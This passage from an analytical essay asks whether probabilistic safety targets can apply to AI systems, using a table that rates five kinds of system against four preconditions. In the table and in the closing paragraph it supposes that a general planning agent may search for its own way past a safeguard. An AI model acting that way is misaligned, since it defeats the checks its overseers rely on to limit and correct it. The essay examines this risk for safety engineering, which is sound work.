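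Even so, Zanotti and colleagues think people can foresee many of the misuses. Anyone who knows that a model writes code can predict that somebody will try to make it write malware. But analysts lack a probability for such misuse before the system is in wide use. This gap is closer to Knight's uncertainty than to Carpenter and colleagues' problem, and experience could reduce it if next year's use resembles last year's.

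### Which preconditions fail for which systems

A probabilistic safety target requires four conditions. Engineers must be able to state what the system is for and rate how severe each failure would be in the setting where it happens. Surprises must become rarer with experience, and the chance of failure must not depend on someone or something working around the safeguards. The table applies these conditions to five kinds of AI system, and its entries are judgments about typical cases.

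| System | Stated functions | Severity can be graded | Surprises become rarer | Nothing works around the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads one type of medical scan | Yes | Yes | Yes, while scanners and patients stay similar | Usually |
| Spam filter | Yes | Mostly | Only until senders change their methods | No, spammers do |
| Agent that can only change flight bookings | Yes | Mostly | Probably | Some customers may try |
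| General chatbot | No | Only for a known use | Not reliably, because users bring new tasks | No, some users do |
| General agent that plans its own work | No | Only for a known use and known access | Not reliably, because tasks and tools both change | No, and the agent itself may |

The scan reader differs from an aircraft in degree. Its makers can list missed tumours and false alarms, and hospitals can count both. Hospitals may never collect enough cases to support a failure rate as low as one in a billion, but more cases would bring them closer.

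A narrow system's error rate can also become unreliable, as the spam filter shows. The filter has one function and a very short list of failures, yet last year's error rate may be useless once spammers find a new trick. This matters little for spam because a lost email is rarely a catastrophe. A bomber who found a new trick to get past a narrow classifier screening airport luggage could do far more harm, so the classifier's error rate on ordinary bags could not serve as a safety target against bombers.

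The booking agent also differs in degree, as long as its only tool is the booking system. Its worst action is limited, and an airline already knows much about what goes wrong with bookings. If the airline gave it email and a web browser, it would start to move down the table.

For the general chatbot, the difference is one of kind because of the missing functions and because new tasks keep arriving. Testing more answers would improve the estimates for known uses but set no upper limit on the risk from unknown ones. Most effects of the chatbot's advice still depend on a person acting on it, which may prevent some harm, but developers can't reliably estimate how often.

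The general agent is the clearest case of a difference in kind, because it fails every precondition and may also search for its own way past a safeguard. But the same model could run the booking agent, and the airline could list that agent's failures and grade most of them. Whether a target is possible therefore depends less on the model than on the tasks and access people give it.
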